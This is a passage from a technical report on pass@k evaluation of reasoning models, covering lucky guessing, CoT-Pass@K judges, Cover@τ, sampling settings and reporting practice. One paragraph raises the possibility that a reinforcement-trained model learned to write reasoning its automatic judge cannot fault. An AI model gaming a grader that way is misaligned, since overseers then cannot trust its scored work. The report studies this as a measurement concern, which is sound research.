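4. Count gains and losses separately, and use the sign test if there are only a few. Resampling can be misleading in that case. With four losses and no gains on 30 problems, only 1.4% of the resampled sets would contain no losses, so the 95% interval would exclude zero even though the sign test gives a p-value of 0.125.

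5. Draw fresh samples from both models for every problem on the list of losses, and do the same for the gains. Checking only the losses would remove false losses while leaving false gains in place. Use only the fresh samples to estimate how far the success probability changed on these problems.

6. To make a claim about a training method, repeat the training with several seeds and report the result of each run.

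## Does success at large k show reasoning or guessing?

Even a statistically solid crossover doesn't show what the starting model was better at. Math verifiers usually check only the final answer, so a model with flawed reasoning can still reach the right number by chance given enough attempts. Fine-tuning that makes a model's answers less varied would then lower pass@k at large k simply because the model makes fewer different guesses. Some of the lost problems would be ones the starting model never knew how to solve.

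### The odds of a lucky answer

If a problem has N possible answers and a model picks one at random each time, then

pass@k from guessing = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

| Possible answers | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3% | 66% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 12% | 23% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.013% | 0.026% | 0.1% |

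The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved the same number with 1,024 samples, and the base model solved only four more. These totals alone don't show that either model could reason through the hardest problems.

The lists of solved problems are better evidence, because all 19 problems the tuned model solved were among the 23 the base model solved. If each model had solved a random selection of the 30 problems, the chance of this complete overlap would be about 1 in 6,000. If both could really solve the same 12 problems and were guessing on the other 18, the chance would still be only about 1%. Success therefore seems to have depended more on the problem than on luck, although two related models may also tend to make the same guesses.

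*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, partly because a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer. This limit guards well against lucky guesses on the AIME, where 32 random guesses solve about 3% of problems, but not on a test with 30 possible answers per problem, where they solve 66%.

Guesses can also be better than random, because some answers are more common than others. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested a baseline that lists the most frequent answers in the MATH training set, regardless of the problem. The first 1,000 answers on the list included the correct answer to 73% of 128 test problems. A thousand samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97%, but ten samples followed by 990 answers from the list covered 91%. The list has an advantage because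 models often repeat answers and the list never does.

All the Pythia models did worse than the list, which casts doubt on whether results like Pythia-160M's 57% coverage of MATH with 10,000 samples reflect reasoning. Yona and colleagues read ten Pythia-12B solutions that reached the correct answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. By contrast, Brown and colleagues checked 105 Llama-3-8B-Instruct solutions that reached the correct answer on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90%. How much of a model's coverage comes from guessing therefore depends on the model and the test.

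### Programs and formal proofs

Guessing is much harder in programming because a program has to pass several tests at once. If each test has 1,000 possible outputs, a program that produces random outputs has a 1 in a million chance of passing two tests and a 1 in 10^30 chance of passing ten. Yes-or-no problems are easier to guess and need many more tests, since random answers would pass ten tests about once in 1,024 attempts.

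A formal proof has no short final answer to guess. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that formal proofs avoid the problem of correct answers with flawed reasoning, because the proof checker examines the reasoning. In coding tasks, faulty tests can let wrong programs through, but this is a verifier error rather than a lucky guess.

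### Counting only valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter score for mathematics, CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. A sample counts as a success only if its final answer is correct and another language model judges its reasoning valid. The estimate uses the same formula as pass@k, but c counts only the samples that pass both checks.

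The study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, judged each solution three times. The study calculated separate scores for solutions that the judge accepted at least once, at least twice or all three times.

With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and then overtook it as k grew. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 test, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model could not have memorised its answers.

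For example, the judge rejected a base model's solution to a 2024 problem about the diagonals of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model reached the correct answer, 480, but it assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the intersection of the diagonals in the wrong place.

The other benchmarks gave less evidence that training had extended the model's reasoning. On MATH and AMC23, the base model could usually find a valid solution given enough attempts, so the trained model had little advantage at large k. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training it only on math problems with whole-number answers. They also compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from it, and found no clear gap on either AIME exam at large k, even with the stricter score. The clearest evidence against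 a real crossover therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers could favour valid reasoning. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a problem use valid reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 5% of the time. With large groups of rollouts, GRPO gives valid attempts an average advantage of +3.3 and flawed ones −0.07, so valid reasoning becomes more common. But nearly three quarters of the correct answers in this example come from flawed reasoning, and training reinforces those attempts too. The argument also leaves out updates from other problems, so it doesn't rule out the loss of rare valid solutions.

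Their own training run shows that lucky answers can persist. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time. Yet on the median problem, the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers.

### How far can an automatic judge be trusted?

The judge that Wen and colleagues used is not very accurate on harder material. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had language models grade 292 competition proofs that human experts had also graded. R1-Qwen3-8B, apparently the same model as Wen and colleagues' judge, graded 70.7% of the proofs correctly. Only 36% were valid, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64%. In a separate check of the human grading, two experts agreed on 90.4% of proofs.

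Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the model's accuracy only to 71.3%. Wen and colleagues expected repeated checks to reduce errors rapidly, but their calculation assumes that checks err independently, and a judge that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. Full proofs may be harder to grade than solutions with a numerical answer, so these figures don't directly give the judge's error rate on the AIME.

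Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested Wen and colleagues' judge on solutions of that kind. They took 720 solutions with correct answers from two Qwen3.5 models and introduced errors automatically. In one version, they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning and left the final answer unchanged. The judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges also accepted altered solutions as often as the originals. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference.

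A judge that misses a changed number in an otherwise sound solution may still catch an unfounded assumption, which is a more obvious fault. For older models, CoT-Pass@k partly separated success by reasoning from success by guessing. Taşaltı and colleagues found that it was on average 19.7 points below pass@k for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points below it for current ones. Newer models may guess less, or their mistakes may be harder for the judge to spot.

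A judge that is equally lenient with both models can't easily explain Wen and colleagues' result. Accepting flawed solutions pushes CoT-Pass@K towards ordinary pass@k, where the base model does well, so leniency should have narrowed the trained model's lead. A more serious possibility is that the judge favoured the trained model, perhaps by rejecting the base model's valid but untidy solutions or accepting the trained model's flawed but polished ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors. They reduced the risk by reading solutions to problems where the base model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning, and agreed with the judge's rejections.

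Human graders confirm that correct answers with flawed reasoning are common, especially on hard problems. Wang and colleagues had people check solutions from several Llama and Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was higher on harder benchmarks. It was also much higher in pass@N than when a scoring model picked one of the N samples. Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. In tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Neither study compared models before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether flawed solutions raise pass@k more before or after training.

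### Requiring a minimum success rate

*Beyond Pass@k* instead uses Cover@τ, a score that doesn't need a judge. Cover@τ is the share of problems on which a model's success probability p is at least τ. When τ is well above 1/N, random guessing rarely succeeds often enough for a problem to count.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. Since the slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), adding up the slope from 0 to p gives the score for one problem:

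1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, for τ from 0 to p

A given value of τ contributes to this integral only for problems where p is at least τ. The share of such problems is Cover@τ, so averaging over the whole set gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) form the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 they are equal everywhere, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 128, 95% of the weight is on values of τ below 0.023, and at k = 1,024, 95% is on values below 0.003. Pass@k at large k therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds, and hardly on how often. A model with higher Cover@τ at every τ also has higher pass@k at every k, so two pass@k curves can cross only if the Cover@τ curves cross too.

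The paper tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and five versions of it trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. One test used probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of automatically generated mathematics problems. The starting model solved every problem at least once with 8,192 samples, but the test set had only 30 different answers, so random guessing would do the same.

On a version of the test that differed from the training problems, the starting model far outperformed the trained ones at large k. Its Cover@τ was also high for τ below 0.01, but by τ = 0.025 its coverage had dropped sharply and its lead had disappeared. If this version also has about 30 possible answers, random guessing would succeed on about 3.3% of attempts. The starting model's lead would then come from problems it solved less often than random guessing would, which is very weak evidence of reasoning.

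The paper also reports Cover@τ at two higher thresholds, both as an average over five OMEGA tasks and for a set of integration problems from Reasoning Gym. KL-Cov is a training method meant to keep the model's outputs varied.

| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMEGA | Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| OMEGA | GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| OMEGA | KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |
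| Reasoning Gym | Starting model | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning Gym | GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| Reasoning Gym | KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

Both methods beat the starting model at both thresholds. Another of the five methods, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct solutions, scored below the starting model on all three measures for Reasoning Gym. None of these figures can reveal a regression at large k, because a problem with p = 0.02 doesn't count at either threshold but has a pass@256 of over 99%.

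Cover@τ has the same limitation when used as a test for guessing. It excludes every problem with a success rate below τ, whether the successes are lucky answers or valid solutions. If a model finds a valid proof once in 200 attempts and a proof checker can recognise it, the proof is useful, but Cover@0.025 would not count the problem. A low success rate p suggests guessing only if it is close to the rate that guessing would produce on that problem.

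### Solutions checked by hand

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions themselves. They chose problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where lucky guesses should be most common, and looked at whether any of the correct answers came with valid reasoning. One valid solution is enough to show that the model can solve the problem by reasoning.

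| Test | Base or original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 problems | 23 of 25 problems |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 problems | 4 of 6 problems |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 problems | 7 of 8 problems |

For the AIME, Yue and colleagues first removed problems that looked easy to guess. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem several times without reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems showed a similar trend to before. The base model had solved seven of the 18 in fewer than 5% of its attempts, but the researchers left one out of the count because its solution skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was valid.

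The filter can't rule out guessing on the AIME. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so a few hundred direct answers to a problem would usually include no lucky guesses, and the problem would stay in the set. The filter is better at removing problems whose answers the model guesses correctly unusually often.

The GSM8K check is good evidence that a base model's rare successes can come from real reasoning. With 24 of 25 problems confirmed, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 80% to nearly 100%. But GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and both models reached a correct answer on the same number of hard ones, so the check is little help in explaining a crossover on harder tests. On the AIME, five of six gives an interval from 36% to nearly 100%, and four of six gives 22% to 96%. Given these results, the base model could be guessing less than the tuned one,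 or considerably more.

The checks also mixed lost problems with retained ones. The base model's lead on the AIME depends on four lost problems, so reading all its correct answers to those four would have tested more directly whether it had a valid solution to each.

Yue and colleagues' programming results are a stronger reply to the guessing objection. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which guessing can't plausibly explain. The tests included 279 problems from version 5 of LiveCodeBench, as well as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. However, Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. AceReason's 7-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 samples, and Skywork-OR1-7B did so on version 6. Something other than guessing must explain the disagreement about programming.

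### Which losses can guessing explain?

Guessing can explain a large loss only if k is large compared with the number of plausible answers. Suppose ten AIME problems are too hard for both models, and the starting model guesses at random on them while the tuned model always repeats one wrong answer. Guessing would give the starting model a lead of about two problems at k = 256 and six at k = 1,024. Guessing could therefore produce a net loss of four AIME problems at k = 1,024, like the one Yue and colleagues found.

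Guessing can also produce small gaps at moderate k. At k = 128, random guesses among 1,000 answers solve 12% of problems, so the starting model would gain a two-point lead by guessing this way on about 17% of the test if the tuned model never guessed. That is close to a worst case, because a model that works through a problem tends to repeat a few wrong answers instead of choosing evenly among 1,000.

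The starting model's success rate on each lost problem, p, is a better guide to whether it was reasoning or guessing than the size of the gap. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes most of the loss to problems with p between about 0.002 and 0.10. Guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers gives p = 0.001, which is below that range, but guessing among 30 answers gives p = 0.033, which is inside it. Of the 152 lost problems that Yuan and colleagues counted, 32 had at least five successes in 256 samples before training. On a given problem, random guessing among 1,000 answers would produce that many successes in about one of every 140,000 sets of 256 samples, but guessing among 30 answers would produce eight or nine successes per set on average.

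Guessing could therefore plausibly explain losses on short-answer problems that the starting model solved about as often as chance would predict. It can't explain losses on problems where p was far above chance, or on programming problems with thorough tests. In Countdown, the answer is the arithmetic expression itself, which the checker evaluates, so a correct answer can't hide flawed reasoning. Zhou and Li's model still lost 33 of the 91 Countdown problems it had solved earlier in training.

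## Which k should an evaluation report?

The right k depends on the claim. For a claim about a system in use, k is the number of attempts the system will make and check, while a claim about what a model can solve at all needs a much larger k. Two careful evaluations of the same pair of models can therefore disagree about which is better, so it is safest to publish the whole pass@k curve.

### How the verdict changes with k

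In the variation on the earlier 100-problem example, fine-tuning lowers p on 20 problems from 0.05 to 0.001 instead of to zero. The table shows pass@k for both models over a wider range of k.

| k | Starting model | Tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 37.0% | +24.0 |
| 16 | 53.6% | 51.5% | −2.1 |
| 64 | 77.7% | 60.5% | −17.3 |
| 256 | 80.0% | 64.5% | −15.5 |
| 1,024 | 80.0% | 72.8% | −7.2 |
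| 4,096 | 80.0% | 79.7% | −0.3 |

The tuned model scores far higher than the starting model at k = 1, slightly lower at k = 16 and much lower at k = 64. By k = 4,096 the gap in pass@k has almost disappeared, even though the tuned model needs 1,000 attempts on average to solve each of the 20 problems and the starting model needs only 20.

Pass@k reveals a loss best when k is large enough that the starting model usually succeeds within k attempts, but small enough that the tuned model usually fails. In this example, that means a k between about 20 and 1,000. Below that range, neither model solves the 20 problems reliably. Above it, both do, so a larger k is not always a stricter test.

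### Where published curves cross

Published crossovers range from just above k = 4 to several hundred. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo et al., 2025) reports the lowest, for VL-Rethinker-7B, a vision model trained with reinforcement learning. On a subset of MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, it did better than its starting model up to k = 4 and worse after that. Guessing may have contributed, because some MathVision problems are multiple-choice. With five options, four random guesses include the right answer 59% of the time. Yue and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions from their own MathVision test.

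At the high end, the pass@k curves in Yang's four GRPO runs crossed between k = 178 and k = 234, and AceReason found no crossover up to k = 1,024.

Task difficulty explains part of this range. In the original 100-problem example, the starting model moves ahead at k = 14. If every 0.05 success probability in the example were ten times smaller, at 0.005, the crossover would come at k = 139, about ten times as large. The curves would have the same shape and approach the same limits, but an evaluation that stopped at k = 128 would miss the crossover.

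The type of task matters too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained two Guru models from the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used GRPO on 92,000 examples from mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and questions about tables. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k curve crossed its base model's at k = 64, while the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues, both Guru models solved a wider range of problems than their base models. The smaller model stopped improving at around k = 32, while the larger one was still improving at the largest k tested.

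Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposes models to a lot of mathematics but few puzzles of this kind, so models have more to learn about the puzzles from reinforcement learning. Their one-attempt scores fit this explanation. Guru-7B scored 39.4% on Zebra Puzzles, while three other models, trained from the same base with reinforcement learning mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less. Some of the gain could also come from learning the answer format.

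They also suggest that a stronger base model may discover new solutions more easily. The AIME results are weak evidence for this because the test has only 30 problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for DAPO-32B, which started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model but eventually fell behind it on the same exam. The two studies used different training data and sampling settings.

### Temperature and top-p

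Sampling settings can change a pass@k curve as much as training does. Cheng and colleagues normally sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7. Suppose a correct solution needs a token with a probability of 0.15, and another token has a probability of 0.75. A top-p of 0.7 always removes the needed token, while a top-p of 0.95 would keep it. When they raised the temperature or top-p, the Guru models' pass@k improved at large k. They recommend treating pass@k as informative but not as a complete measure of what a model can solve.

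Using the same temperature for both models doesn't make their outputs equally varied, because reinforcement learning usually lowers a model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. To test whether this explained the crossover, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better. They conclude that lower entropy contributes to the trained model's lower pass@k but doesn't fully explain it.

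Matching entropy can't restore the base model's variety exactly, because a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including steps where only one token makes sense. Suppose training changes the probabilities of two reasonable tokens from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.98 and 0.02. A temperature of 2.8 would restore the original split. But at a step where one token has a probability of 0.999 and a thousand wrong ones share the rest equally, the same temperature would pick a wrong token 88% of the time unless a top-p filter removed them. Matching entropy in practice takes a smaller increase in temperature, but that increase still makes wrong tokens more likely as it restores variety.

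A shared temperature shows only how the models compare at that setting, so an evaluation can also use the best temperature for each model at each k, chosen on separate problems. This shows how well each model can do with suitable settings.

Xiao and colleagues' ProxyThinker changes sampling in another way, without training the model it is applied to. At each token, it takes the difference between the scores that a small trained model and its starting model give each candidate, and adds half of it to a larger model's scores. At k = 1, a 32-billion-parameter model using ProxyThinker did better than both the unmodified model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. From k = 2 onwards, its results fell between theirs, with the unmodified model ahead at larger k. Changing only the sampling therefore produced much of the same trade-off as training.

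### Prompts, response limits and cost

Prompts also affect the two models differently. Evaluators often show a base model a few worked examples so that it answers in the expected format. Yue and colleagues left these out to treat both models alike. Their base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but still produced correct, properly formatted answers given enough samples. Worked examples would probably have raised the base models' scores at small k and made the curves cross at a lower k.

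In some models, the evaluator can turn a long reasoning phase on or off. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 16.7 points above its baseline after training when it always chose the most likely token. With the reasoning phase on and k unchanged, it scored 23.6 points below. A low token limit can also distort the comparison, as with DeepScaleR, whose crossover disappeared at the shortest limit.

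Two models given the same k may also generate different numbers of tokens. In the 100-problem example, the tuned model leads by 13.8 points when both models get four attempts. If its solutions are four times as long, the starting model could make 16 attempts with the same number of tokens, and it would lead by 53.6% to 43.7%. Adjusting for length favors the tuned model if training shortens its responses. When Cheng and colleagues trained on one subject at a time, responses became longer in mathematics and science but shorter in programming, logic and questions about tables. Plotting pass@k against the average number of tokens generated would show which model does better with the same number of tokens.

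### Problems that models fail 1,024 times

Large k causes a different problem on easy benchmarks. The base model already solves nearly everything, which leaves little room to measure improvement. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) is a benchmark of problems that open models with up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even with 1,024 attempts.

They started with 53,682 problems from two existing collections. They kept those with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice questions and problems that referred to missing figures. They discarded every problem that a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To screen out wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reproduced the listed answer within two attempts. After removing duplicates of problems in standard benchmarks,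 they had 184 candidates.

They drew 1,024 samples for each candidate problem from 21 models. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed. All 11 models they classed as base models failed the same 41 of these. The problems aren't necessarily hard for people. On a ten-point scale of human difficulty estimated by GPT-5, the full set has a median of 4, and the hardest of the 41 scores 6.5.

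An evaluator tests a fine-tuned model by taking the problems its starting model failed and measuring the share that the fine-tuned model solves within 1,024 attempts.

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Problems the starting model failed | Newly solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL version 1, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
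| ProRL version 2, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues think Skywork-OR1 may have done better than the other reinforcement learning models because its training encouraged more varied attempts. They caution that the distilled models had different starting points and training, so the table isn't a controlled comparison of methods.

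They chose k = 1,024 partly because the models trained with reinforcement learning solved few additional problems as the number of attempts approached it, and partly to limit compute. The project used more than 20,000 GPU hours.

The smallest gains in the table could be due to chance. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 36% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,024 attempts. If ten of the 115 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model failed had this p, the same model would solve about six of them in another 1,024 attempts, as many as DeepScaleR did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise testing the starting model again before training it, which would reveal such chance gains. Chance is much less likely to explain the distilled models' gains.

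MATH-Beyond can't detect lost problems, because the starting model solves none of the test problems. An evaluation of regressions also needs a benchmark on which the starting model often succeeds but still has room to improve.

### Capability, training and use

Yue and colleagues use large k to measure capability. They point out that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Large k is reasonable for testing what a model can still produce, but solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little use without a verifier and gives later reinforcement learning few successes to learn from.

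*RSPO* proposes using the same k for training and evaluation. Its method multiplies the update for each correct rollout by an estimate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of pass@k. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, the weight is 8 if one rollout is correct, about 1 if four are correct and zero if ten or more are. Training therefore stops reinforcing correct rollouts on problems the model already solves most of the time. In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics benchmarks, models trained for k = 1, 2, 4 or 8 tended to do best when the evaluation used the same k.

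*RSPO* attributes the crossovers in Yue and colleagues' results to training for k = 1 and testing at a larger k. It argues that researchers should agree on the right k for measuring reasoning before asking whether reinforcement learning improves it. The mismatch is a plausible cause, since training for pass@1 gives little incentive to preserve success on problems with small p. But even if it is the cause, the fine-tuned models still do worse at large k, and *RSPO* trained only for k up to 8, well below most published crossovers. Researchers are also unlikely to agree on one k, because they use pass@k for different purposes.

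In *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, Yu (2025) considers pass@k a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. On any one problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by the slope of pass@k with respect to p, the model's pass@1 on that problem. The two gradients therefore point in the same direction. When p is near zero, the slope is large, but the model rarely samples a success to reinforce. When p is near 1, the slope approaches zero and learning stops.

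The point about rare successes is correct, and changing the multiplier can't solve that problem. The rest of the argument is weaker. A model learns from many problems at once, and changing their relative weights can change the direction of the combined update. Stopping updates near p = 1 can also be useful, because it limits the overtraining described earlier. Yu also points out that pass@k and pass@1 converge as the model concentrates on one correct solution, but on that problem they converge because both approach 100%.

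Evaluators should report pass@8 for a deployed system that can make eight attempts and check them all. If the system can't check its answers, they should report pass@1 or the accuracy of whatever method it uses to choose an answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* adds that pass@1 often matters even when a system can make several attempts, because the system may need to respond quickly or may lack a verifier for some requests.

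### When training for pass@k lowers pass@1

Choosing too large a k for training can cause the opposite regression, in which pass@k improves and pass@1 falls. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* measured this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8. It repeated the training five times with different seeds, each time using 2,000 MATH problems, and tested each model on 500 others with 32 samples per problem. These are the average scores:

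| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% margin of about half a point. The cosine similarity between the two scores' gradients also fell from +0.03 to −0.25, so by the end, a small step along one score's gradient would lower the other score.

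The first 250 steps produced nearly three quarters of the gain in pass@8 but just over a third of the loss in pass@1. Stopping halfway would have been a better compromise, much as stopping early can preserve coverage when training for pass@1.

Whether the final model is an improvement depends on how often the system can check its answers. Suppose the system makes eight attempts when a verifier is available and one otherwise, and that both kinds of request are equally difficult. Training for pass@8 then raises the overall success rate only if a verifier is available for more than about 59% of requests. At that share, the gain of 1.65 points on checked requests cancels the loss of 2.40 points on the others.

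### What to report

A useful report of pass@k lets readers calculate the score for the k they care about and see what might have changed the verdict. It should include:

- **The number of samples and successes for each problem.** With n and c for both models, readers can estimate pass@k at any k up to n and compare the models problem by problem.

- **The full curve and a main k chosen in advance.** Values such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough, up to about a quarter or half of n, with a simultaneous band if the report claims a crossover. Verma recommends using pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them after seeing the results. Labels also need care. Cheng and colleagues' "avg@32" is the average accuracy over 32 samples, so it estimates pass@1, not pass@32.

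- **The sampling and checking settings.** These include the temperature, top-p, prompt, token limit and rules for extracting answers, as well as the share of unfinished responses and average number of tokens for each model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some checkers read only the first boxed answer in a response and others only the last, so either kind can reject a solution that another accepts. If the verdict changes at another reasonable temperature, the report should give both results.

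- **The numbers of gained and lost problems at a stated k.** The change in coverage gives only the difference between them.
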